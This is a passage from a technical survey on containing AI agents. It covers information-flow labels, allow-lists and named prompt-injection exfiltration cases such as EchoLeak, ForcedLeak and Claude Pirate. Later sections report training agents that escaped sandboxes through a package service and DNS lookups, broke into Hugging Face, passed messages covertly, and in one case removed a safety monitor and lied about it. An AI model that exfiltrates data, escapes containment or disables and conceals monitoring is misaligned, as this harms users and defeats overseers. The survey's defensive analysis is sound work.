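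Sometimes the agent's next step depends on what the emails say, as when the user asks it to create a calendar event if anyone has requested a meeting. The quarantined model can then answer a yes-or-no question, and FIDES reveals only that answer. Costa and colleagues include an answer's type in its label because a yes or no carries one bit and is unlikely to contain an instruction, while free text can contain anything. An owner may therefore choose to trust short answers. If the data is secret, the owner should also limit the number of answers, since 128 yes-or-no answers could reveal a 128-bit key.

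If none of this is enough, the model can read the variable itself. The model's input then takes on the stricter label, and the policy blocks some tools the model could use before. The check runs in the planning loop, which is ordinary code.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that confidential data does not flow directly to a destination whose readers are not allowed to see it. The guarantee does not cover what somebody could infer from the agent's choices. If the agent takes one permitted action when a secret number is odd and another when it is even, an observer can learn which it is, although the agent never sent the number. Lampson would have called this a covert channel. Costa and colleagues judge a stronger guarantee too restrictive, because it would essentially ban publicly visible actions after any use of secret data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) objects that this gap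 is largest in systems like agents, where data readily turns into instructions and an agent's choices can leak information efficiently.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals. An ordinary agent with no policy checks suffered 152 successful attacks. FIDES with its checks turned off suffered 21, and with the checks on it suffered none. Checks also brought the ordinary agent's total to zero, so FIDES's contribution is to let an agent complete more tasks under the same checks. The percentages of tasks completed without an attack were:

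| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Simple average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent with checks. For a team without such checks today, the relevant comparison is probably the fall from 84% to 50%. A better model, OpenAI's o1, narrowed that gap. With o1, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points, and its travel score rose from 41% to 68%, mainly because o1 was better at using variables.

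Many of the failures were intentional. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule forbids when the file is untrusted. The user may have a good reason to trust that file, but the label does not record it.

The test conditions also favoured FIDES. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks perfectly, whereas a real owner would have to guess which fields to label. They also excluded three attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful against FIDES, after manually checking such cases. Some of the cases altered the agent's text without violating a policy. Excluding them is reasonable for a test of the policies, but a count of zero successful attacks does not mean that the injected instructions had no effect. The tests also left out the restricted yes-or-no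 answers, so they do not show how well that feature works.

### Successors and newer models

These results come from older models. *Language-Based Agent Control*, from May 2026, reran 105 AgentDojo attacks on CaMeL and on its own system, ELBA. Every model it tested resisted all the attacks even with policy enforcement turned off, so the benchmark can no longer show how much security enforcement adds. Newer models may still be unsafe without enforcement, since OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5.

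ELBA relaxes the division between two models. A subagent that reads untrusted data may still call tools, but its label then restricts which ones. This would suit the coding agent, which could read the issue and keep working on the code, losing only the tools that could do harm.

Most existing tools don't have labels, so *APPA* (2026) uses much the same pair of labels as FIDES but allows some of them to be missing. When data comes from an unlabelled tool, APPA records the data's source as unresolved and makes the cautious choice. It permits only actions that would also be permitted if the labels were complete. An owner can therefore label the most important tools first and the rest later, though APPA may needlessly refuse some actions in the meantime.

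*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a check that runs just before each message is sent. The check extracts the message's destination and content, then compares who can read the destination with the content's label. It receives every record that might have contributed to the message, so it can catch a paraphrase or coded reference that a scan of the text would miss. If the message would send sensitive records to a recipient not covered by any rule, the check decides separately whether to release them.

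The paper also claims that FIDES leaves all enforcement to the language model, which would make it open to manipulation. This conflicts with Costa and colleagues' own account, in which the planning loop blocks a forbidden call even when the model requests it.

### Why labels and policies are hard to use

Someone has to decide who may read each document, which sources to trust and which actions matter. Progent uses a model to make some of these decisions, and GitHub's defaults cover common cases, but neither accounts for what a particular company considers confidential. A private design document mislabeled as public would pass every check described here.

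Labels also tend to spread. Each output inherits the labels of all its inputs, until every piece of data has every label and the agent can do almost nothing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. The coding agent would reach this point quickly if the key entered its input. Even a comment that said "fixed" would then carry the key's label, and the confidentiality rule would block it.

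One possible remedy is to replace the all-or-nothing label with an estimate of how much information an output carries about each input. Another is to give documents with a verified author a more permissive label, so that the agent could follow signed documentation but not an issue filed by a stranger. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds which messages influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. All three methods let the agent do more, but each adds a judgement that could be wrong.

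Free-form code may be the hardest problem for a coding agent. *The LLMbda Calculus* points out that an agent's programs do not exist until it runs, so nobody can analyse them beforehand, and the system has to track labels during execution. CaMeL's interpreter can do this for programs it runs itself, but it cannot follow data through a compiler, a shell command or the project's test suite. To be safe, the system must assume that their output depends on every file they could read, so if one of those files holds the key, the agent can no longer post the test results.

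A gateway that checks tool calls has even less information, because it receives a test run as one permitted call. Progent's proxy version also misses calls to the agent's built-in tools if those calls don't pass through the proxy. If the attacker's altered test reads the key and opens its own connection to code.example, no argument check or label rule at the tool layer will detect the write. The sandbox has to keep the key away from the test, and the firewall has to block the test's direct route to code.example so that the gateway is the only way to write there.

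## When an approved destination can pass data to an attacker

The person who approves a host for an allow-list usually has one use in mind, such as installing packages, but the list records only the host. Anthropic's help page *Create and edit files with Claude* advises cautious companies to start with no network access and then add package managers and specific domains as needed. This treats a vetted domain as an acceptable risk. Anthropic's engineers drew a harsher conclusion from a leak in one of their own products. They now think of each entry as a "capability grant", because it lets the agent use every function the host offers.

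Data sent to an approved host can reach an attacker in four ways:

- The host serves many customers, including the attacker.
- The host publishes or forwards what it receives.
- Somebody else takes over the host's name.
- The proxy checks one name, but a different service receives the data.

### A host that also serves the attacker

In 2025, Anthropic let the code that Claude runs in its chat service make network requests. The default setting, "Package managers only", permitted a short list of hosts. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, points out that the first host on the list was api.anthropic.com, which programs use to access Anthropic's services and which is not a package manager.

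That interface can store files. It puts each file in the account whose key comes with the request, even if that key doesn't belong to the person using Claude. In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained injected instructions. Claude then saved the user's last conversation to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. Each upload could be up to 30 MB. The list's designers presumably assumed that traffic to Anthropic's own interface would belong to the user.

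Rehberger reported the problem on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, calling the problem a model safety issue and therefore out of scope. Five days later, the company told him that such leaks are in scope and that it should not have closed the report. Treating the problem as a safety issue suggests making the model refuse more reliably. Rehberger's first attempt had worked, and Claude then refused his injected text for some time before he found a way around the refusals. He considered the problem a security flaw in the network settings, and proposed instead that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

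In January 2026, the security company Prompt Armor showed that Claude Cowork had the same weakness, because an attacker's key could direct its uploads to the attacker's account (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). Anthropic fixed this much as Rehberger had suggested. A proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine now intercepts requests to the interface and passes only those that carry the token issued to that session. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere.

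Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's request. However, code that took control of the virtual machine might also be able to tamper with the proxy. An egress proxy outside the machine would avoid that problem but would need another way to learn which token belongs to the session.

Anthropic describes this repair only for Cowork. For the chat service, its help page lists other measures, including a classifier that looks for injected instructions and a limit on how long a task can run. It also advises users to watch Claude and stop it if it uses data unexpectedly. Turning off network access would have blocked Rehberger's upload, though connectors to outside tools can still communicate when the network is off. The page gives two defaults for network access on the Team plan, off in one place and on for package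 managers in another, so owners on that plan should check their setting.

### A host that forwards what it receives

Browsers can also enforce an allow-list if a website sends them a Content Security Policy (CSP), which lists the hosts from which a page may load images, scripts and other material. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and documents, had a CSP meant to stop its answers from loading images from unknown hosts, because an image's address could carry confidential data to that host.

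In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way around the policy and named it EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports. An attacker sends an employee an email containing injected instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot about her work, Copilot retrieves the email and follows the instructions, adding an image whose address contains data from her files. The browser loads the image automatically, so the employee doesn't have to click on anything. The policy would have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server, but it allowed requests to a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web addresses to create previews, and this service could forward the request to the attacker's server.

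Microsoft had approved one of its own services, apparently assuming that data sent there would stay with Microsoft. It fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published its findings in June, and customers did not need to act. Microsoft reported no known exploitation. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

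Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now removes some kinds of links and embedded images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict external communication. They don't say whether the Teams service still forwards requests or the policy still permits it. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) doesn't mention EchoLeak, but says the company responds to such reports by blocking the route and looking for variants.

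Microsoft blocked the Teams route but evidently did not find every other approved service that could fetch an address for an attacker. In June 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, another way to steal data from Copilot, which required the victim to click a link. According to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*, the attack got past the CSP by having Microsoft's search engine, Bing, make the outgoing request. The Next Web reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw and had no evidence of malicious use.

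### A domain with a new owner

Salesforce sells software for managing customer records, and its Agentforce product lets companies run agents on those records. In 2025, researchers at the security company Noma found an attack on Agentforce that they called ForcedLeak. A stranger could put instructions in a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent followed those instructions, collected customer data and sent it out in an image request.

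Salesforce's CSP should have limited where that request could go, but it allowed a domain whose registration had expired, so anyone could buy it. O'Reilly reports that the researchers bought it for about five dollars. Every check then treated the leak as ordinary traffic to a trusted domain. Whoever approved the domain may have been right about its owner at the time, but the list could not record a change of owner.

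Noma told Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published its findings on 25 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Between those dates, Salesforce took back control of the domain and, from 8 September, stopped its agents from sending output to any URL not on a trusted list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that administrators have to add every external domain their agents need.

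Taking back the domain closed the leak Noma had found. The new enforcement limits other leaks, but it could not have stopped this one while the expired domain was still on the list. Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company's products, quotes Noma saying that the enforcement ensures trusted domains are "appropriately maintained". But comparing an address with a list does not reveal who owns the domain, so somebody still has to check the owner. Because administrators add their own domains, Salesforce's customers now have to do much of that checking.

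O'Reilly's article uses ForcedLeak to argue that ordinary code should check every consequential action an agent proposes, regardless of why the agent proposed it. The advice is sound, but one of the checks it recommends, an allow-list of destinations, would not have stopped ForcedLeak.

### A name that hides the destination

Domain fronting can leak data even when the owner is right to trust every approved host. A program making an encrypted web request normally names the host twice, once when it opens the connection and again inside the encrypted request. A content delivery network, which serves many customers' websites from the same machines, may use the second name to choose which site responds.

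Suppose an approved documentation site and collector.example use the same network. The altered test could give the proxy the documentation site's name, then name collector.example inside the encrypted request. A proxy that does not decrypt the traffic would approve the connection, and the key would go to the attacker without reaching the documentation site.

Anthropic warns that code in Claude Code's sandbox could use domain fronting, but it doesn't describe an actual case. Domain fronting works only if the content delivery network accepts a request with two domain names that don't match, so the risk depends on the company that runs the network, which the allow-list's owner may never have heard of.

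### Browser allow-lists in 2016

EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both got past a Content Security Policy. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues measured how often these policies fail, long before anyone used them to contain agents. They searched an index of about 100 billion web pages and found policies on roughly 1.7 million hosts. Many hosts used the same policy, which left 26,011 distinct ones to analyse.

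The study was about cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in a visitor's browser. A policy can prevent this by naming the hosts from which the page may load scripts. Of the 15 hosts that websites most often approved for scripts, 14 had a feature that an attacker could use to bypass the policy. About 76% of the distinct policies had script allow-lists that attackers could bypass. When other mistakes are included, such as permitting any script written directly into the page, attackers could bypass almost 95% of the policies.

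These percentages do not apply directly to agents, because they concern hosts that supply code to a page, whereas an agent's allow-list limits where data can go. A host may be dangerous for one purpose and harmless for the other. The cause of the failures is more relevant. Website owners typically approved a whole host to get one library from it, which also approved everything else the host served. Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended approving individual scripts instead, by marking each one with a random value that an attacker cannot predict. Cowork's session token similarly ties approval to one session's requests rather than to the whole host.

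### Repairs and their limits

The table shows which problems each repair addresses if it works as intended.

| Repair | Host also serves the attacker | Host forwards data | Domain changes owner | Names do not match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower entries | If the path identifies the customer | If the rule excludes the forwarding function | No, but fewer domains need checking | No |
| Requests limited to one account | Yes, for uploads to another account | No | No | No |
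| Checks on domain ownership | No | No | Yes, from the next check | No |
| TLS inspection | Only with further rules | Only with further rules | No | Yes |
| Content scanning | If it recognises the data | If it recognises the data | If it recognises the data | If it recognises the data |
| OpenAI's link check | For data in the address | For data in the address | For data in the address | Not if code opens its own connection |

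A small calculation shows why shorter lists help. In the earlier formula, s was the chance that an approved destination serves the attacker. Suppose each host has a 2% chance of doing so, independently of the others. For a list of k hosts, the chance that at least one does is

s = 1 − 0.98^k

If each approved host independently has a 2% chance of being useful to an attacker, the chance that at least one is useful is about 0.06 for three hosts, 0.18 for ten and 0.76 for seventy. OpenAI's ready-made list for Codex has roughly seventy hosts. The 2% is invented, and real hosts differ widely. A code host where anyone can open a repository is almost certain to be useful to an attacker, so blocking writes to it may help more than removing twenty obscure hosts from the list.

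An owner can also limit an entry to certain paths, but this helps only if the path distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones. In Rehberger's attack, the key determined which account received the file. A path rule could have blocked all uploads, but it could not have blocked only those to the attacker's account.

Limiting requests to one account solves that problem if the proxy rejects every other credential. Keeping the owner's key at the proxy is not enough, because injected text can supply a key of its own. The limit also does not help when the agent's own account can publish. An attacker could read the coding agent's comment on a public issue even though it came from the right account. Anthropic's deployment guide therefore advises owners whose agents have broad credentials for an approved domain to make sure the agent cannot use that domain to leak data or trigger other network requests.

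Checking domain registrations takes little effort and would probably have caught the expired domain in Salesforce's policy. It may miss a domain that changes owners without expiring, for example when one company buys another. Agent owners can reduce this risk by removing domains from the allow-list once their agents stop using them.

TLS inspection counters domain fronting by letting the proxy compare the name inside the request with the one it approved. Inspection alone would not have stopped Rehberger's upload, because both names would have been api.anthropic.com. The proxy still needs inspection to enforce the account limit, because it has to read a request to find the credential in it.

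Content scanning could in principle catch all four kinds of leak, because it checks the data rather than the destination. But it has to recognise the data, and the scanner that Rahman and Kim improved still missed an encoding they had not anticipated. Reddy and Gujral suggest also flagging unusually long answers and random-looking text, which may indicate encoded data. Even so, they expect monitoring of outgoing data to fail against a leak like EchoLeak and a strict CSP to stop it, though they ran no experiments to test this. Copilot already had a CSP, so a strict one would have to exclude every host that forwards requests.

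A scanner also has to be somewhere the data passes. In a 2025 attack called ShadowLeak, an email led ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that browses the web for its user, to send inbox data to an attacker's address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the request came from the service rather than the user's browser, so the victim's company might have had no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and the paper says the attack was not evidence of a campaign against the public. Information-flow control tracks data by its labels rather than its appearance, but somebody has to label the data first.

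OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes checking a link's whole address instead of only its host. OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a link that starts at a trusted site can end at an attacker's. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that users might learn to click through them.

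OpenAI keeps an index of addresses found on the public web by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent opens a page or loads an image automatically, OpenAI's software checks the index for the exact address. If the address is there, the agent can open it, because an address that exists independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data. Otherwise, the software prompts the agent to try another site or leaves the decision to the user.

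This check would probably have stopped a leak like EchoLeak or ForcedLeak, because an image address containing fresh confidential data would not have been in the index, regardless of who owned the host or whether it forwarded requests. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), by March 2026 the same mechanism also covered page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research. When the software detects a possible leak, it either blocks the request or shows the user what would be sent.

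Users must still approve some ordinary links. OpenAI's example is a car search link that includes the user's city so that the service can find nearby cars. ChatGPT also asks users to confirm every link to websites that have asked OpenAI not to catalogue them.

If an injected instruction makes the agent choose one of N public pages according to a secret, whoever runs those pages can learn up to log₂ N bits from the visit, or 10 bits for 1,024 pages. This leaks data much more slowly than putting the secret in the address, but repeated visits could add up. A larger gap is that OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address. Rehberger's attack sent the file in the body of the request, to the same address any customer would use.

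## When an approved service opens an indirect route

EchoLeak worked because an approved Microsoft service, designed to fetch web addresses, fetched one for the attacker. Other services forward nothing in normal use but have connections of their own, and an agent that finds a flaw in such a service may be able to use that service's connections. In both cases the agent gains an indirect route, which is a path to a forbidden destination through a permitted service that can reach it. The route can stay open even when the allow-list is correct and fully enforced, because the list governs only the agent's own connections.

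### How one entry enlarges an agent's reach

An agent's reach is everything it can obtain through the services on its allow-list. To work it out, an owner starts with the approved destinations, adds every host that those destinations can connect to, and repeats the step until no new hosts appear. If x → y means that x can connect to y, the reach of agent A contains every y at the end of a chain

A → x₁ → x₂ → … → y

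of any length. The allow-list controls only the first arrow.

Suppose the coding agent's company replaces the public registry on the allow-list with a package service on its own network. The service downloads packages from the registry and passes them to the agent. The example has four nodes: the agent, the package service, the registry and collector.example. The package service is the only entry on the list, but what the agent can reach depends on what that service is allowed to contact.

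| What the package service may contact | The agent's reach |
|---|---|
| Any host | Package service, registry, collector.example |
| The registry only | Package service, registry |
| Nothing, because staff copied the packages in beforehand | Package service |

The first row shows the worst case, in which a list with one entry gives the agent three destinations, including the one its owner most wanted to exclude. This can happen only if the service has a function that forwards requests or a flaw that lets the agent control it. The table also assumes that the registry forwards nothing itself. An owner should still plan for the worst case, because a review of the service can find only the flaws that somebody recognises.

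Under Lampson's transitivity rule, a confined program may call only programs that are trusted or also confined. The rule would require one of the lower rows unless the company trusts the package service completely. A company can apply the rule to its own package service, but the coding agent's user could not apply it to a code host that somebody else runs.

### The July incident

OpenAI had a package service of this kind in the environment where it trains and tests models. The service was there partly for security, so that agents could install software without contacting public registries directly. The service itself had internet access so that it could download packages, as in the first row of the table.

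Agents in training began trying to use that connection in early May 2026, and some had succeeded by 26 May. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the functions it knew to be vulnerable, withdrew a shared credential and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents used a different flaw to reach the internet again. The repairs had blocked known ways to misuse the service's connection but left it in place.

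On 9 July, an agent that had escaped its sandbox and taken control of the surrounding virtual machine tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the attempt, but the agent then went through the package service. Over the following days, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents also left each other messages in the package service, which required no outside connection. Two agents can communicate through any storage that both can read and write. If one has a longer allow-list, the other may be able to reach the additional destinations by asking it for help.

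The escape was slower than it looks in GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), which puts the compromise of the service within roughly the first half hour of the test. OpenAI's technical report, published two weeks later, shows that agents had been probing the service for two months, and that while those attempts were succeeding, OpenAI trained the model mainly responsible for the escape.

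### The September incident

By September, OpenAI had removed live internet access from the training of its most advanced models and given them saved copies of web pages instead. On 20 September, a model in training got around this restriction using DNS lookups. Pogled.info's *Пробойната в DNS*, a Bulgarian article that relays reporting by Axios, says the agent had to find biographical details about a person from a few clues. Its search tool returned nothing. The DNS server could still contact outside servers, so the agent used lookups to send its question to another company's chatbot.

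TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes the escape to a gap in DNS filtering. A name server forwards queries it cannot answer, so one that accepts any name lets the agent exchange data with the owner of any domain on the internet. Somebody had evidently assumed that the name server could not be used to communicate with the outside. An agent's owners can easily overlook the name server when they list what the agent can reach, because nobody approved it as a destination. The sample Kubernetes policy described earlier had the same gap.

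OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert 15 minutes after the activity began, according to Pogled.info. TechSpot reports that the company's kill switch then failed. That alert was quick by the standards of most security teams, and one that early would limit an agent that needs hours to explore a network. But it would come too late to protect a secret key, which is short enough to send out in a few lookups.

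### What the incidents show about hijacked agents

Neither incident involved an injected instruction. The agents were looking for answers to tasks that OpenAI had given them. An indirect route works the same way whatever the agent's reason for using it, so an attacker who had hijacked one of these agents could have used the same routes. The July agents also sent data out, including a key that the package service used to sign credentials, so an attacker could have used that connection to steal data.

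The incidents are weak evidence of how often a hijacked agent would find such a route. In July, OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards, which in its later tests could cut this behaviour more than 100-fold. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. A coding agent repairing one bug has less time, an easier task and usually no other agents to share discoveries with. But an attacker who already knows of a flaw could describe it in the injected text, and the agent would then need little persistence.

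### OpenAI's new architecture

OpenAI writes in its technical report that denying the agents direct internet access "proved insufficient" because they could exploit services that offered "transitive paths" to the outside. In the new design, OpenAI assumes that any workload, supporting service or machine may be compromised, including through an undiscovered flaw.

OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet through other services as well as directly. They can get web content only from a service that holds saved pages. Other research workloads may use that service to fetch live pages, but only case by case. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing every other service that these workloads can contact. It had already removed the package service from this environment in July.

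Two separate layers block network traffic, one at the sandbox and one in the wider cluster of machines, and high-risk code also has to run in virtual machines. If the sandbox's network rules fail, the cluster's rules should still refuse the connection. But the second layer doesn't help against an indirect route that both layers permit. In the four-node example, a second firewall that also allows the agent to contact the package service would not have stopped a request to collector.example, because the service makes that request itself. The limit on what the service may contact gives more protection here than the second firewall. Name resolution is another indirect route that two otherwise independent layers could both allow.

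OpenAI also monitors its approved connections for intrusions, signs of exfiltration and unusual volumes of data. This addresses a weakness of proxy logs, in which a leak through an approved service looks like normal use. A volume check would probably have flagged a copied dataset but missed a single key.

### Changes since the September pause

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape and resumed on 1 October. During the pause, it set teams of agents to attack its research environments. It described the results on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, parts of which several news outlets reproduced.

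By OpenAI's account, its offline training was already in place before September, although many headlines presented it as the response to that month's events. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model found a way outside the "offline world" it had been given. The attacking agents had found unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that these weaknesses let agents escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI then strengthened enforcement with software patches, tighter network restrictions and better monitoring and shutdown systems.

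According to The Tribune, OpenAI also said that none of the routes to the internet its agents found was both trivial to use and hidden from its monitors. This assurance is narrow, since the agents did find ways out, and it depends heavily on the monitors.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version at the time. A company that installed every released update would still have been running the flawed code. This is a good reason to limit what a service can contact even when its software is up to date.

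The attacking agents also communicated without a network. In a test described by The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, two agents in separate virtual machines shared a physical processor. One agent changed what the processor kept in its cache, and the other measured how long data took to load. This let them pass made-up secrets between the machines. Lampson described this kind of covert channel in 1973.

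Such a channel lets one agent pass data to another but cannot reach collector.example by itself, so its importance depends on what the second agent is allowed to contact. An owner who gives agents different allow-lists should probably avoid running them on the same processor.

### Choosing between separation and filtering

Engineers and commentators have argued for four remedies. The table shows how each would affect the three kinds of indirect route.

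| Remedy | Package service with its own connection | Name lookups | Agents on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete separation from the internet | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Offline copies of packages and web pages | Closed if the service cannot fetch anything new | Open unless blocked separately | Open |
| Limits on each service's own egress | Narrowed to the hosts the service needs | Closed if the limits cover the name server | Open |
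| Layered controls with monitoring | Harder to exploit, and easier to detect | Harder to exploit, and easier to detect | Detected in some cases |

#### Complete separation

*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach) reports that, after the July incident, some security experts said ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for models with the strongest hacking abilities. They said tests may need a fully isolated environment.

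Erik Vaughan, a cybersecurity entrepreneur whose conference talk appears in Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, points out that the failure in July was not of an air gap, which physically separates a computer from other networks. OpenAI had relied on a software setting on shared cloud machines. Vaughan wants physical separation for systems such as power grids, water supplies and air traffic control. Where data has to leave such a system, he would use a data diode, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction.

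But Vaughan is mostly trying to keep AI away from critical systems, not to confine an agent. He would forbid AI inside the separated network, since an air gap can't protect the network from an AI that the operator runs inside it. His argument supports using physical separation as a barrier, but he doesn't explain how to get useful work out of an agent behind one.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, says that air-gapping AI data centres would mean stationing research teams inside them, and he doubts that the extra security would justify the burden. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI says that training needs many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments. A coding agent that uses a remote model could not work at all without a network connection.

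Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, has objected that even air-gapped computers might communicate, for example through heat. Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Researcher Warns Air-Gapped Computers Can Talk Through Heat. Technically, He's Right*, agrees that this is physically possible but thinks more practical threats deserve attention first. That seems right for anyone deciding how to confine an agent today, because the agents in both incidents used ordinary network services, which an air gap would have cut off.

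#### Offline copies

OpenAI's offline world combines a large indexed collection of saved web pages with simulated applications. Agents can search, browse and practise using software there without affecting anyone else's systems. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI thinks training and most testing don't need the live internet. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI will keep this training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". The Vanguard USA also reports that Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' live access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.

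An agent working offline cannot get recent information, open a page that nobody saved, or act on a real service. The coding agent, for example, could install saved packages, but it could not read an issue filed that morning or post a reply. These limits may be acceptable for training.

A web cache, which stores copies of pages, can also open an indirect route if it fetches missing pages on request. In May, agents in one of OpenAI's experiments had internet access through its web cache, an approved service with its own connection. OpenAI found that the agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, and that one agent then set up a relay for web requests there. To close that route, operators have to fill the cache separately and make the service that agents use unable to fetch anything.

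#### Limits on each service

GitLab's more modest lesson from July is that the owner should restrict what the allowed destinations can contact, as well as what the agent can, because an allow-list gives an agent "the reach of any destination it can take over". The package service should be able to contact only the registries it serves. With this limit, shown in the second row of the four-node table, the agent can't reach collector.example even if it gains full control of the service's software, provided that something outside the service enforces the limit.

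GitLab also recommends blocking functions that agents never need. A program that installs packages only downloads files, so it has no reason to contact the service's administrative functions or to renew credentials there, a function that agents abused in June. If the service had also refused all uploads and other changes, the agents would have had more difficulty leaving messages in it. More broadly, GitLab recommends patching and monitoring any internal service that untrusted code can contact to the same standard as a service exposed to the internet.

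This approach takes little away from the agent, so it is the most practical first step for the coding agent's company. It makes more work for the owner, who has to keep a separate list for every service and update it when a registry moves. The approach also works only for services the company controls. GitLab can advise a customer to restrict its own package service, but the customer cannot restrict what a public code host or a model provider contacts.

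#### Layered controls with monitoring

OpenAI's August plan combined several imperfect barriers with monitoring, so that no single compromise would be enough to reach the internet. This preserves more access than complete separation, but without the simple assurance that no connection exists. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards for research has also brought great cost and delays.

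Monitoring had previously covered only part of this work. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a wider system in which classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

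That rule addresses a failure that better detection alone would not have fixed. On 27 June, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Staff traced the activity to an evaluation whose agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Monitoring also has to work when agents try to evade or disable it. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found an exploit in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that neither organisation had verified the fixes. Separately, during internal coding work, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra removed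 a safety monitor and then lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA. Like an egress proxy, a monitor should therefore run where the agent cannot change it, and the agent should be halted if the monitor stops.

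## What restriction costs and who may extend the list

If an owner removes too many destinations from an agent's allow-list, the agent can no longer do its job. Whether the list can both protect the owner and leave the agent useful depends partly on how much work it blocks and on who can add destinations to it when the agent gets stuck.

### Boundary-Bench

The most detailed measurement of the cost is Boundary-Bench, which Davidovich and colleagues published in August 2026. They gave coding agents the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which include compiling software, repairing a Git repository and setting up a server. They tested 12 pairs of model and harness, and ran every task three times under each of three policies:

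- Control: the agent has administrator rights, can write to the whole file system and can contact any host.
- Non-root: the agent loses its administrator rights but keeps its file and network access.
- NIST-derived high: the agent can write only to its workspace and a few other directories, cannot regain any privileges, and can contact only 205 domains, through a compulsory proxy. The name refers to a US government catalogue of security controls.

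The researchers adapted the 205 domains from the default list for the web version of Claude Code and added none for particular tasks. They didn't tell the agents about the limits, so an agent discovered a limit only when an action failed.

Under the strictest policy, all 12 pairs completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. These four include both ends of each range:

| Model and harness | Success, control | Success, strictest policy | Change in points | Change in cost |
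|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% | 74.9% | −7.1 | +167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% | 74.2% | −9.7 | +29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% | 53.9% | −18.0 | +16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% | 55.1% | −18.3 | +21.4% |

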